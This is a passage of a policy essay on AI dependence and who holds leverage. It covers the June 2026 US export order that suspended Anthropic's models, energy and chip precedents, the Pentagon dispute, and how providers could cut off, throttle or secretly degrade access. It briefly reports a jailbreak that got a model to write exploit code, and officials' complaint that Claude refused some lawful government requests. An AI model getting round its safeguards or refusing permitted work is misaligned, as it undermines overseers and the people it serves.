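Counts of users make the AI companies look even more dependent on foreigners. Muppidi's *OpenAI's International Conundrum* cites an estimate that nearly 90 per cent of ChatGPT's users are outside the United States and Canada. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported Anthropic's figure that nearly 80 per cent of consumer usage of Claude, its assistant, comes from outside the United States. But many users pay little or nothing, and Anthropic still makes most of its money in the United States.

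A provider that cuts off a customer loses revenue, but not necessarily profit. If it is short of computing power, it can sell that customer's share to somebody else and lose very little. If demand is weak, the spare capacity earns nothing. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and would have to pay those bills with fewer customers.

That leaves K, which nobody outside the companies can measure directly. Anthropic has warned investors about something like it. Government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, but the company told investors that official hostility could also drive away commercial customers and partners, and that another export order like the one in June could do "significant reputational harm". Companies routinely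 list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence.

Anthropic's sales suggest that K can be small. The company cut off Windsurf in 2025, and its revenue grew twelvefold that year. Its two most advanced models were unavailable for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and its revenue rose by 47 per cent in the following quarter. Neither case is conclusive, because demand for AI was growing fast enough to hide many departures, and other customers could see Windsurf as a special case and blame the June interruption on Washington. Still, anyone who claims that customers will leave a provider after one cut-off has to explain why these customers apparently didn't.

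### Reiners on Europe's fears

Nick Reiners makes a similar argument about the US government in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. He says that Europeans misread the June order as a rehearsal for coercion. In his account, officials reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak (a way around the model's safety controls) and used export controls because they had no other tool. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without ordering some of the country's most profitable companies to stop serving their customers.

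Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, reaches the same conclusion about motive. He allows that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but he doesn't think anyone should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies.

They are probably right that the June order wasn't meant to put pressure on Brussels, since it also locked out Anthropic's own foreign employees. But a government can discover by accident that it has leverage. Reiners himself reports that the European Union asked for a guarantee of future access and didn't get one, and he thinks Washington wants to keep the right to use its dominance when convenient. Both points count against the claim that Europe has little to worry about.

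His stronger point is that governments have easier ways to apply pressure. A government that can impose tariffs or withhold military help will usually try those first, so a cut-off is likely only in a serious dispute. That offers some reassurance to a ministry arguing about data protection rules, but much less to one that expects a confrontation over territory or war. Most of the lost revenue would also fall on the companies rather than the government.

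*The New Network Literature* (Stuster 2021), a review of a book on weaponized interdependence, gives an example of a government accepting losses of its own. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme even though Turkish firms made parts for the aircraft and finding new producers was likely to cost more than $1.5 billion.

Reiners is more worried about the effects of the fear itself. He argues that talk of a kill switch is pushing Europeans towards Chinese open-weight models, and that the United States should guarantee access before it loses the market.

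### What happened when Russia stopped the gas

The best evidence that people adapt better than they expect comes from Germany in 2022. The country had been getting about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia. In March, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, a group of economists estimated what a complete stop to Russian gas would cost, and their estimate started a public row. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy, and the chancellor called such use of mathematical models irresponsible. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) recounts the row and compares the forecasts with what happened.

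In June, Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of capacity, and later to about 20 per cent. On 31 August it stopped the flow completely.

Germany bought gas from other countries, including American liquefied gas that arrived through Dutch terminals. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it also used about 20 per cent less gas than in previous years, with industry using 26 per cent less and households 17 per cent less. Production in energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals and glass fell by up to a fifth, but the damage didn't spread through the rest of industry, as many people had feared it would.

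| Estimate | Effect on German output |
|---|---|
| Moll and his coauthors, March 2022 | 1–3% loss in the first year |
| Studies funded by trade unions and business associations | 6–12% loss |
| Research institutes and the central bank, 2022, if gas ran short | 8% to more than 10% loss |
| Official GDP figures | Growth of nearly 2% in 2022, then a fall of 0.4% in the last quarter |
| Krebs, comparing the outcome with pre-war forecasts | 4.3% loss in the first year |

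*The Energy Crisis in Germany* (Krebs 2023), the source of the last row, disputes the optimistic reading. Because the German economy had been about to recover strongly from the pandemic, Krebs compares the outcome with forecasts made before the invasion. On that measure, Germany lost about €100 billion of output in a year, more than it lost in the first year of Covid-19 by the same method. Real wages ended up 3.4 per cent below forecast. Krebs adds that the most alarming forecasts assumed a gas shortage, which Germany avoided partly by luck.

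Krebs had published one of the 12 per cent estimates, so both sides were defending earlier positions. His 4.3 per cent also includes the war's other economic effects, such as greater uncertainty and the response of monetary policy, so it probably overstates the effect of losing Russian gas. Even so, it is well below the worst forecasts, and Germany got through the gas crisis, though it was expensive.

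Moll and colleagues explain this result with a production function, a formula that links an economy's output to its inputs. Suppose gas accounts for a share a of all costs and only a fraction x of the usual gas is left. In a standard version of the formula, output as a fraction of normal is

[a × x^ρ + (1 − a)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In the previous section, σ measured how easily a buyer can switch suppliers. Here it measures how easily the economy can replace gas with something else, and it can be far below 1. If σ is zero, losing 20 per cent of the gas means losing 20 per cent of output. If σ is just 0.05, the loss is only 2.7 per cent. This small amount of flexibility reduces the loss so much because gas is a small share of total costs (a is about 1 per cent).

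The same formula shows how much Germany relied on its other suppliers. If it had replaced none of the Russian gas, x would have been 0.45 instead of 0.8, and output would have fallen by about 43 per cent with the same σ and a. That isn't a realistic forecast, because people find more substitutes over time, but it suggests that small adjustments, which can absorb a partial shortage, can't make up for losing most of an input.

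The hospital group could cope with losing a fifth of its AI capacity in much the same way, by keeping the model for urgent referrals and having staff write the easy letters themselves. If the group lost one company's model but could buy another, it would be in Germany's position. If one government cut off every good model at once, the group would be closer to the 43 per cent case.

### Fear did its work before the pipeline closed

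The months before Russia cut off Germany's gas matter more for deterrence than the months after. Germany chose to keep importing Russian gas instead of sanctioning it. Moll and colleagues write that many people also saw the government as softer on Russia, and slower to support Ukraine, partly because it feared losing the gas. They calculate that Germany could have done without Russian gas from the end of March 2022 and still ended the following winter with its storage about a quarter full. If so, its leaders held back because they overestimated Germany's dependence.

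This is a serious problem for the sceptics' argument. A minister has to decide using her advisers' estimates of L, T and s, and she won't learn the true values unless the cut-off happens. If people habitually underestimate how well they can adapt, the threat deters them even though it is weaker than it looks. Hirschman would also have predicted BASF's warnings, because the firm had grown by relying on cheap imports.

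Russia's conduct also counts against the credibility argument. Russia cut off Germany, an excellent customer. Gazprom, the state gas company, lost most of its European market and reported a loss for 2023, its first annual loss in more than two decades. The decision was terrible commercially, but the Russian government evidently cared more about the war, which means its V was very large.

Russia also treated its customers differently. It stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria when they refused to pay in roubles, but offered Germany a second pipeline as a way out of the crisis. Moll and colleagues describe this as a strategy to divide Europe. An AI provider facing a coalition could do the same by punishing a small member and offering a large one a better contract.

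The threat did fail in the end. Once Russia had stopped the gas, Germany had no more gas to lose by offending it, and within a year Germany was managing without Russian supplies. A supplier can cut each customer off completely only once, and then loses its leverage over that customer unless it can offer to restore the supply.

### GPS and encryption

Customers may leave a dominant provider before it cuts them off. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion encourages exit and that repeated coercion speeds it up. The historian Harold James makes the same point about great powers in the book Stuster reviews: "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse."

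Until May 2000, the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system. These could put a receiver's position off by as much as 100 metres. Washington kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis even after the errors ended. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

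Europe went ahead although the United States was its ally and had already restored the better signal. Europe had other motives, such as work for its aerospace industry. But Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial alone was reason enough, because no assurance from Washington could be fully credible.

The new systems took a very long time to build. EU governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, and it began offering services in December 2016. China started BeiDou in 1994 and completed its global network in 2020. For most of that period, anyone who needed accurate satellite navigation still depended on the United States. GPS kept its users even after the new systems arrived, since modern phones usually receive signals from several systems, but the United States lost much of its power to threaten those users.

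The US controls on encryption collapsed faster. In the 1990s the government classified strong encryption as a munition, so American companies either sold weakened versions of their security products abroad or left foreign markets. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the short keys used in the weakened versions in about eight days.

By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. An Atlantic Council article credits open-source alternatives that made the controls hard to enforce, collective pressure from Europe, and commercial demand that made them too expensive to keep. The controls left foreign users with poor security for years and cost American companies sales, but there is no good estimate of the total harm.

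Sceptics like the example of encryption because it is software, as open-weight models are, and software is easy to copy. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it whatever the developer or its government later decides. But a 1990s computer could easily run strong encryption, while a large AI model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so a country can own a copy and still be unable to run it for its hospitals. Encryption also only had to be strong enough that nobody could break it, whereas in a contest a dependent may need AI as good as its opponent's.

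### Huawei and the relaxation of chip controls

The attempt to cut off Huawei is closer to today's disputes because it concerned chips. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. A year later it extended the ban to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and Huawei lost its main chip manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, as a result.

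Huawei's stockpile of chips ran down. It sold its budget phone brand, Honor, and its revenue fell by almost 29 per cent in 2021, partly because of that sale. In 2023 it surprised Washington with a phone whose advanced processor was made in a Chinese factory. By 2024 its revenue was within about 3 per cent of its 2020 peak. Huawei was spending around a fifth of its revenue on research and development, and it had the support of the Chinese state.

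The controls hurt Huawei badly but also helped turn it into a competitor that now makes its own AI chips. In 2025 the US government relaxed its restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China. Reiners says the reasoning was that restricting China's access would only hand the market to Huawei. He takes this as evidence that American officials understand the danger of driving buyers to other suppliers.

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China is the clearest sign so far that people in charge of a chokepoint worry about overusing it. But there may have been other reasons for the decision. Nvidia had lobbied hard for it, and Trump said the government would take a quarter of the proceeds. He also kept Nvidia's newest chips off the Chinese market. That looks like an attempt to keep Chinese buyers dependent on American chips without giving them the best ones,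 which is consistent with the view that dependence deters resistance.

The relaxation may also have come too late. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities were reportedly already discouraging local companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Washington had banned and then allowed again. Buyers that have paid for an alternative because their supply was cut off may not want to return.

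### When leaving takes too long

Some hubs stay dominant after years of heavy use against opponents. The United States has repeatedly turned international finance against its opponents, and Stuster notes that Russian and Chinese payment channels had only limited success. Europe built a separate channel for trade with Iran after the US left the nuclear deal, but many European companies withdrew from Iran anyway. Stuster also doubts that overuse explains as much as James suggests. Rising powers such as China would probably build their own systems in any case, because they can see what the hub's owner could do to them.

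The precedents differ widely in speed. Germany replaced its Russian gas within months because other countries already had gas to sell. Huawei needed about four years and Galileo's builders more than fourteen, because they couldn't buy a replacement and had to build one. A customer that loses one AI model can often buy another, as Germany did with gas, but one that loses access to advanced chips, or to every model from one country, is in a position more like Huawei's. The Atlantic Council article estimates that African countries might need five to ten years to build their own AI capacity. According to Lawfare's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026), Europe's largest investments in independence were still only plans in July 2026.

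A provider's bid for power may be over long before a replacement for its AI is ready. A court might rule on the merger within a year, and an election campaign or a military crisis can be decided in a few weeks. If the hospitals lose their AI a month before the vote, having a better system by 2030 doesn't help the minister.

The sceptics' argument is strongest when a provider has to deal with the same customers indefinitely, because it would lose more in future business than it gained from one threat. But a provider that expects to win a lasting advantage only needs its customers to stay quiet until it has won. If the ministry keeps out of the lawsuit and the merger goes through, the hospitals may later want to leave, but by then the provider will own the company they would have switched to.

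## The case that governments hold the leverage, not providers

Both arguments so far assume that the provider decides whether to cut a customer off. On a third view, that decision ultimately belongs to whichever government can give the provider orders. The hospital's contract is with a company, but the government of the country the company operates from can order it to stop the service, whatever the contract says. Farrell and Newman's jurisdiction condition is the general form of this claim.

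A ministry that accepts this view can still use the deterrence condition, but it has to estimate q, the chance of retaliation, differently, because lost revenue, which sceptics expect to restrain a provider, matters much less to a government. It also has to worry about disputes that would provoke the provider's government rather than the provider. For example, it might sue the provider safely because the provider's government has no interest in the case, then lose access to the model over a tariff dispute that doesn't involve the provider.

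### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cyber security. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

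At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

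The letter covered sending the models to any other country and giving foreign nationals access to them inside the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer visiting Chicago counted as a foreign national, as did some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship or residence status of every user, and it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to do this in real time. Requests also reach a model through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to look for every internal tool and automated agent through which a foreign employee might be using the models indirectly.

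Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. An order about foreigners therefore took Fable 5 away from American hospitals too.

### A doubtful legal basis was enough

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China. The letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and this one had no interagency review.

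The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that either power extended that far. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Mayer Brown, points out that section 744.22 concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign person worldwide.

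Using a model may also not count as an export. US rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable's users never receive the technology, because they get answers to their prompts without seeing the model's trained parameters or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

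The government's best answer probably rests on *distillation*, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the replies. If users can extract the technology this way, giving them access might amount to releasing it. The Harvard essay counters that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreign national in the US as an export.

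Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, long before a court was likely to rule. So a government can stop a service for a few weeks without a strong legal case, because the company faces penalties as soon as it disobeys and a ruling in its favour would come later. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but this time it obeyed and negotiated.

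### The dispute over the government's reason

The letter referred to the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, but gave no details. The administration had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

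Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argues that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter in support.

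Officials gave a different account. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

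Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic ran the comparisons itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and the government has not published its evaluation. Even strong safeguards can leave a serious risk if the model behind them is dangerous enough.

### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described these organisations as American and said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also restored access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

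He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the first letter. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the testers, and significant computing power. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, so not all of it was a concession.

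OpenAI accepted restrictions without receiving such a letter, as far as the public record shows. It previewed its next models to the government. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the product as GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

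### Why June was not a test of deterrence

The June case shows that the US government can make a leading provider withdraw a model worldwide in one evening. It is much weaker evidence that the threat of losing a model deters customers or foreign governments from resisting.

No official presented the order as punishment for something a dependent had done. It affected both Americans and allies, including people who had no quarrel with Washington or Anthropic. The models were only three days old, so few institutions could have built essential work on them, and Anthropic's other models kept running. In the deterrence condition, L was low and s was high for nearly everyone. The main exceptions were the cyber defenders who had been given Mythos 5. A hospital that had used a model for two years would have far more to fear from losing it.

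An indiscriminate cut-off is a poor deterrent. If the US government might withdraw a model from everyone because of a technical report, a ministry is no safer for keeping quiet and would do better to look for another supplier.

The letter of 26 June would be more useful to a government that wanted to deter resistance, because officials who keep a list of approved organisations and can change it at any time can remove one without affecting the others.

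### Executive Order 14409 and the trusted partners

President Trump laid the basis for such lists on 2 June, ten days before the first letter, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a classified test of AI models' cyber security capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

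Under the order, a developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other *trusted partners*. These organisations receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, and the developer and the government choose them together. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

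A developer may refuse the review, but the scheme is not fully voluntary because refusing could bring another letter. At the July hearing, a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure.

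According to a White House official in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the detailed framework was ready by the deadline at the start of August. Fortune (2026) reports that staff went through it with companies on 4 August and that those who attended agreed to it. The White House had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

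Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports leaked details of the 30-day review, during which developers would have to store a model in a high-security environment, restrict their employees' access and keep detailed logs. Several officials would take part, rather than a single agency. The public doesn't know how capable a model must be to qualify, who the trusted partners are, or whether a foreign government can become one.

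The programme has an obvious defensive purpose. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, it makes sense to let power companies and hospitals use it to repair their systems before attackers can use it. The programme also covers only the most capable models, and routine work such as writing discharge letters doesn't require them.

Because of the secrecy, a foreign ministry that does want such a model for cyber defence can't tell what would get it onto the list or removed from it. A cautious official might therefore avoid anything that could annoy Washington, including things that Washington would have ignored. Another might decide that American models are too unreliable, and buy elsewhere.

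### The November rule on rented chips

The American government is also extending its authority over chips. Its controls have mostly covered where chips go, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy them could often rent their computing power from a data centre in a third country. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued an interim final rule to restrict such rentals. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, sets out the rule's terms.

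Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign country if it knows they are going to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The requirement applies above 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the bureau's measure of one chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. An Nvidia H100, launched in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The bureau counts only the computing power available to the restricted companies, but it adds together separate data centres that share their work.

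The duties apply to the exporter and to anyone who holds the hardware, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing it. American operators are not exempt. A data centre that already provides "significant" computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect to continue doing so. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

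As of 18 November the rule was not yet in force. It takes effect when the bureau publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which also starts a 60-day comment period. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the authority to impose all of it. The bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported the bill on remote access, which Congress still had not passed.

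If the rule survives, Washington's control over the chip supply could extend to chips that are already installed. A Malaysian data centre that owns its chips could still need Washington's permission to rent them to a Chinese customer. The exception for American recipients may also deepen dependence on American cloud companies, since it gives those operating in Malaysia an advantage over local ones.

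The rule, though, targets Chinese access and the diversion of chips. It does not penalise a government for opposing an American company. To use it as a deterrent, officials would have to grant or refuse licences for political reasons, which they could do without saying so.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic has also defied its own government. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". The company argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. In February 2026, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

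Anthropic went to two courts to challenge the Pentagon, which had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 was unlawful. That law defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. Lin also found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

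On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under 41 U.S.C. 4713. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), this broader law covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, and the majority did not require malicious intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges' view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

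The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Lin's order also remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering all options, including further review.

Anthropic could afford the punishment. Government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of its revenue, or less than about $680 million a year at the late-2026 rate. Foreign customers, whom an export order can reach, bring in about $23 billion. The true gap is probably smaller, because some contractors will stop using Claude and because Anthropic might have sold much more to the government without the dispute. Even so, the company held out against the Pentagon from February to September but obeyed the Commerce Department in an evening. The government could withdraw only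 its own business as a customer, but its licensing power let it take away other customers' business too.

The dispute also shows that a government can stop a provider more easily than it can make one serve. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the two restrictions, but it ended up removing Claude. A company can obey an order to withdraw a model by switching it off, but it needs people willing to build, adapt and update a model to supply a useful one.

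The government is also several institutions with different aims. In early September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked", while the Pentagon was still defending its blacklisting of the company in court. Axios describes the export controls as the result of a wider clash between the company and the administration, and some of the people involved may have seen the events of June as a second punishment. The terms of the settlement count against that reading, because they concerned jailbreaks, testing and malicious use, and Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and weapons.

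### When a government needs its provider

Companies also cut customers off when no government has told them to, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. A government might be able to forbid this, but only if it notices and cares. If the US government isn't interested in a dispute, the provider has its own leverage, and jurisdiction makes little difference.

A government may also come to depend on a provider. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. Punishing a company becomes harder for the government as those staff give more of their work to its model.

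A government that excludes its own provider brings the loss on itself, so there is no uncertainty about retaliation. Under the deterrence condition, the loss is L × T × (1 − s), where s is the share of the work that other models can take over at once. If that share is 90 per cent, the government suffers a tenth of the full loss. If it is only 20 per cent, the government suffers eight times as much. The Pentagon had other AI contractors and chose to do without Claude. It might have chosen differently if Claude had been running its logistics and the rival models had been a year behind.

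The Pentagon's case rested on worry about its dependence on Claude. According to the appeal record, Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material. Officials argued that commanders could not be sure the model would perform a lawful task when they needed it. They acted on that worry while it was still fairly easy to stop using Claude.

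Governments also depend on the companies for information. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, which summarises a report by India Narrative, argues that Washington relies on private firms to assess and control the most powerful systems. On 29 September six companies agreed in a White House accord to maintain internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee, but the accord contains no enforceable requirements. Under the June settlement, Anthropic's staff will help government testers examine its models. This may be the only practical way to test them well, but a regulator that needs a company's help to understand its product will find it harder to oppose that company.

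A company can also prompt its government to use state power. In June, the administration acted after Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and sells its models, raised concerns. Amazon may not have wanted the models withdrawn, and Kessler denied that a phone call was the basis for the decision. But a provider with enough influence over officials could get its government to make threats on its behalf.

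### How to tell who holds the leverage

A customer that loses access needs to know whose agreement would restore it. In June, Anthropic wanted to restore its models but could not until Lutnick agreed. Windsurf had to persuade Anthropic, and no licence was required. If the decision rests with the government, a contract with a second American company might not help the hospital group, because one order from Washington could cover both providers.

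Open disagreement between a provider and its government shows more clearly who has the leverage. If the government orders a cut-off and the provider keeps serving the customer without a serious penalty, the provider has the leverage. The same is true if the government forbids a cut-off and the provider goes ahead anyway. By this standard, the June case clearly favours the government. The Pentagon dispute is mixed, because Anthropic kept its terms but lost some business.

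A government's reason for backing down also matters. If it lifts an order because its own agencies can't work without the model, it depends on the provider. Lutnick partly relaxed his order after two weeks, and organisations defending American infrastructure were the first to regain Mythos 5. That could be a sign of dependence, but his stated reason was that Anthropic now had appropriate safeguards.

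These tests fail when the provider and its government want the same thing. Suppose Washington supports the merger that the health ministry is suing to stop. The provider could end the hospitals' access and the government could let it, so observers would find neither an order nor a disagreement. The ministry would have no sympathetic authority in Washington to appeal to, and the company would not be eager to restore its service.

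## How a provider could cut off, slow or degrade access, and who would notice

Some company has to carry out the punishment of a dependent customer, whoever orders it, and the three views disagree about what that company can do. If it can target one customer and spare the rest, the punisher loses little. If outsiders can't see the punishment, other customers have no reason to leave. If the punishment is reversible, the company can offer to restore service once the health ministry drops its lawsuit.

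Throttling and degradation are less blunt than a cut-off. *Throttling* means reducing the speed, volume or priority of a customer's access without ending it. *Degradation* means serving a customer a weaker model or worse output than it believes it is getting. Both can cost the provider very little. In the invented example above, cutting off the hospitals lost the provider 24 million pounds in profit. Throttled hospitals would probably keep paying, and if nobody else found out, no other customers would leave. Even a one-percentage-point rise in the provider's chance of winning, worth 20 million pounds, would then be a good return.

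Hidden degradation is better for sabotaging an opponent than for deterring one. A ministry that doesn't know it is being punished has no reason to change its behaviour, and other governments can't learn from the example. The best deterrent is probably pressure that the target recognises but can't prove.

| Means | How fast it acts | Narrowest target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a model account | Minutes | One customer | Demonstrated |
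| Block a country | Hours | Everyone there | Demonstrated |
| Lower a rate limit or priority | Minutes | One customer | Normal business practice |
| Delay access to a new model | Weeks or months | One customer | Demonstrated |
| Retire a model early | Days to months | Usually all its users | Normal business practice |
| Route requests to a weaker model | Minutes | One customer | Possible; no known use as punishment |
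| Suspend a cloud account | Minutes | One customer | Demonstrated |
| Allocate less cloud capacity | Hours to months | One customer | Normal business practice |
| Refuse chips or a licence | Months | One company | Demonstrated |
| Withhold chip software updates | Months or years | One company | Possible |
| Disable chips remotely | Minutes | One chip | Proposed |

"Demonstrated" here means that a company or government has deliberately done this to particular customers or countries, though not necessarily to punish resistance.

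### Models

Each request to a model carries a key that identifies an account. The provider can cut off access by disabling the key, and can restore it just as quickly. If a hospital uses the model to write discharge letters, its software then gets an error message instead of a letter, and staff notice at once and know who is responsible. But a hospital that reaches the model through another company's software uses that company's key, so the provider may be unable to cut off that hospital alone without the software company's help.

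A regional block relies on internet addresses, billing details or information about who owns the customer. It works badly when the provider can't identify the people it is supposed to exclude, as Anthropic couldn't in June 2026.

A rate limit caps how much a customer can send in a given time. Suppose the hospitals send 600 requests a minute during the busiest hour of the morning, and the provider lowers their limit to 400. After an hour, 12,000 requests are waiting. If demand then drops to 300 a minute, the backlog takes another two hours to clear. All the letters eventually arrive, but some patients go home late because of the delay.

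Customers can usually recognise a rate limit because their software receives an error message identifying it. Lower priority is harder to recognise. When computing power is short, the provider can move a hospital's requests to the back of the queue, and the hospital sees only slow answers, as it would on any busy day. Providers also charge extra for faster service, so unequal treatment is normal and does not prove the provider's motive.

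If a provider delays access to a new model, the customer keeps what it already has. The hospitals may not care, but the ministry's cyber defence team might if an attacker gets the model first. The ministry can see that others have the model, but the provider can cite security, regulation or a shortage of computing power, and that explanation may be true.

Providers regularly retire old models because keeping them running uses scarce hardware. Customers then have to retest their instructions and safety checks on a replacement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Retiring a model early usually affects everyone who uses it, so it is a poor way to target one customer.

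Routing requests to a weaker model is the hardest method to notice. The provider's software decides which model answers each request, and OpenAI has openly routed ChatGPT requests between faster and slower versions since GPT-5. The same software could send one customer's requests to a weaker model without any sign of it in the reply or the bill. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) states that the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but customers can do little except trust such assurances.

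### Cloud services

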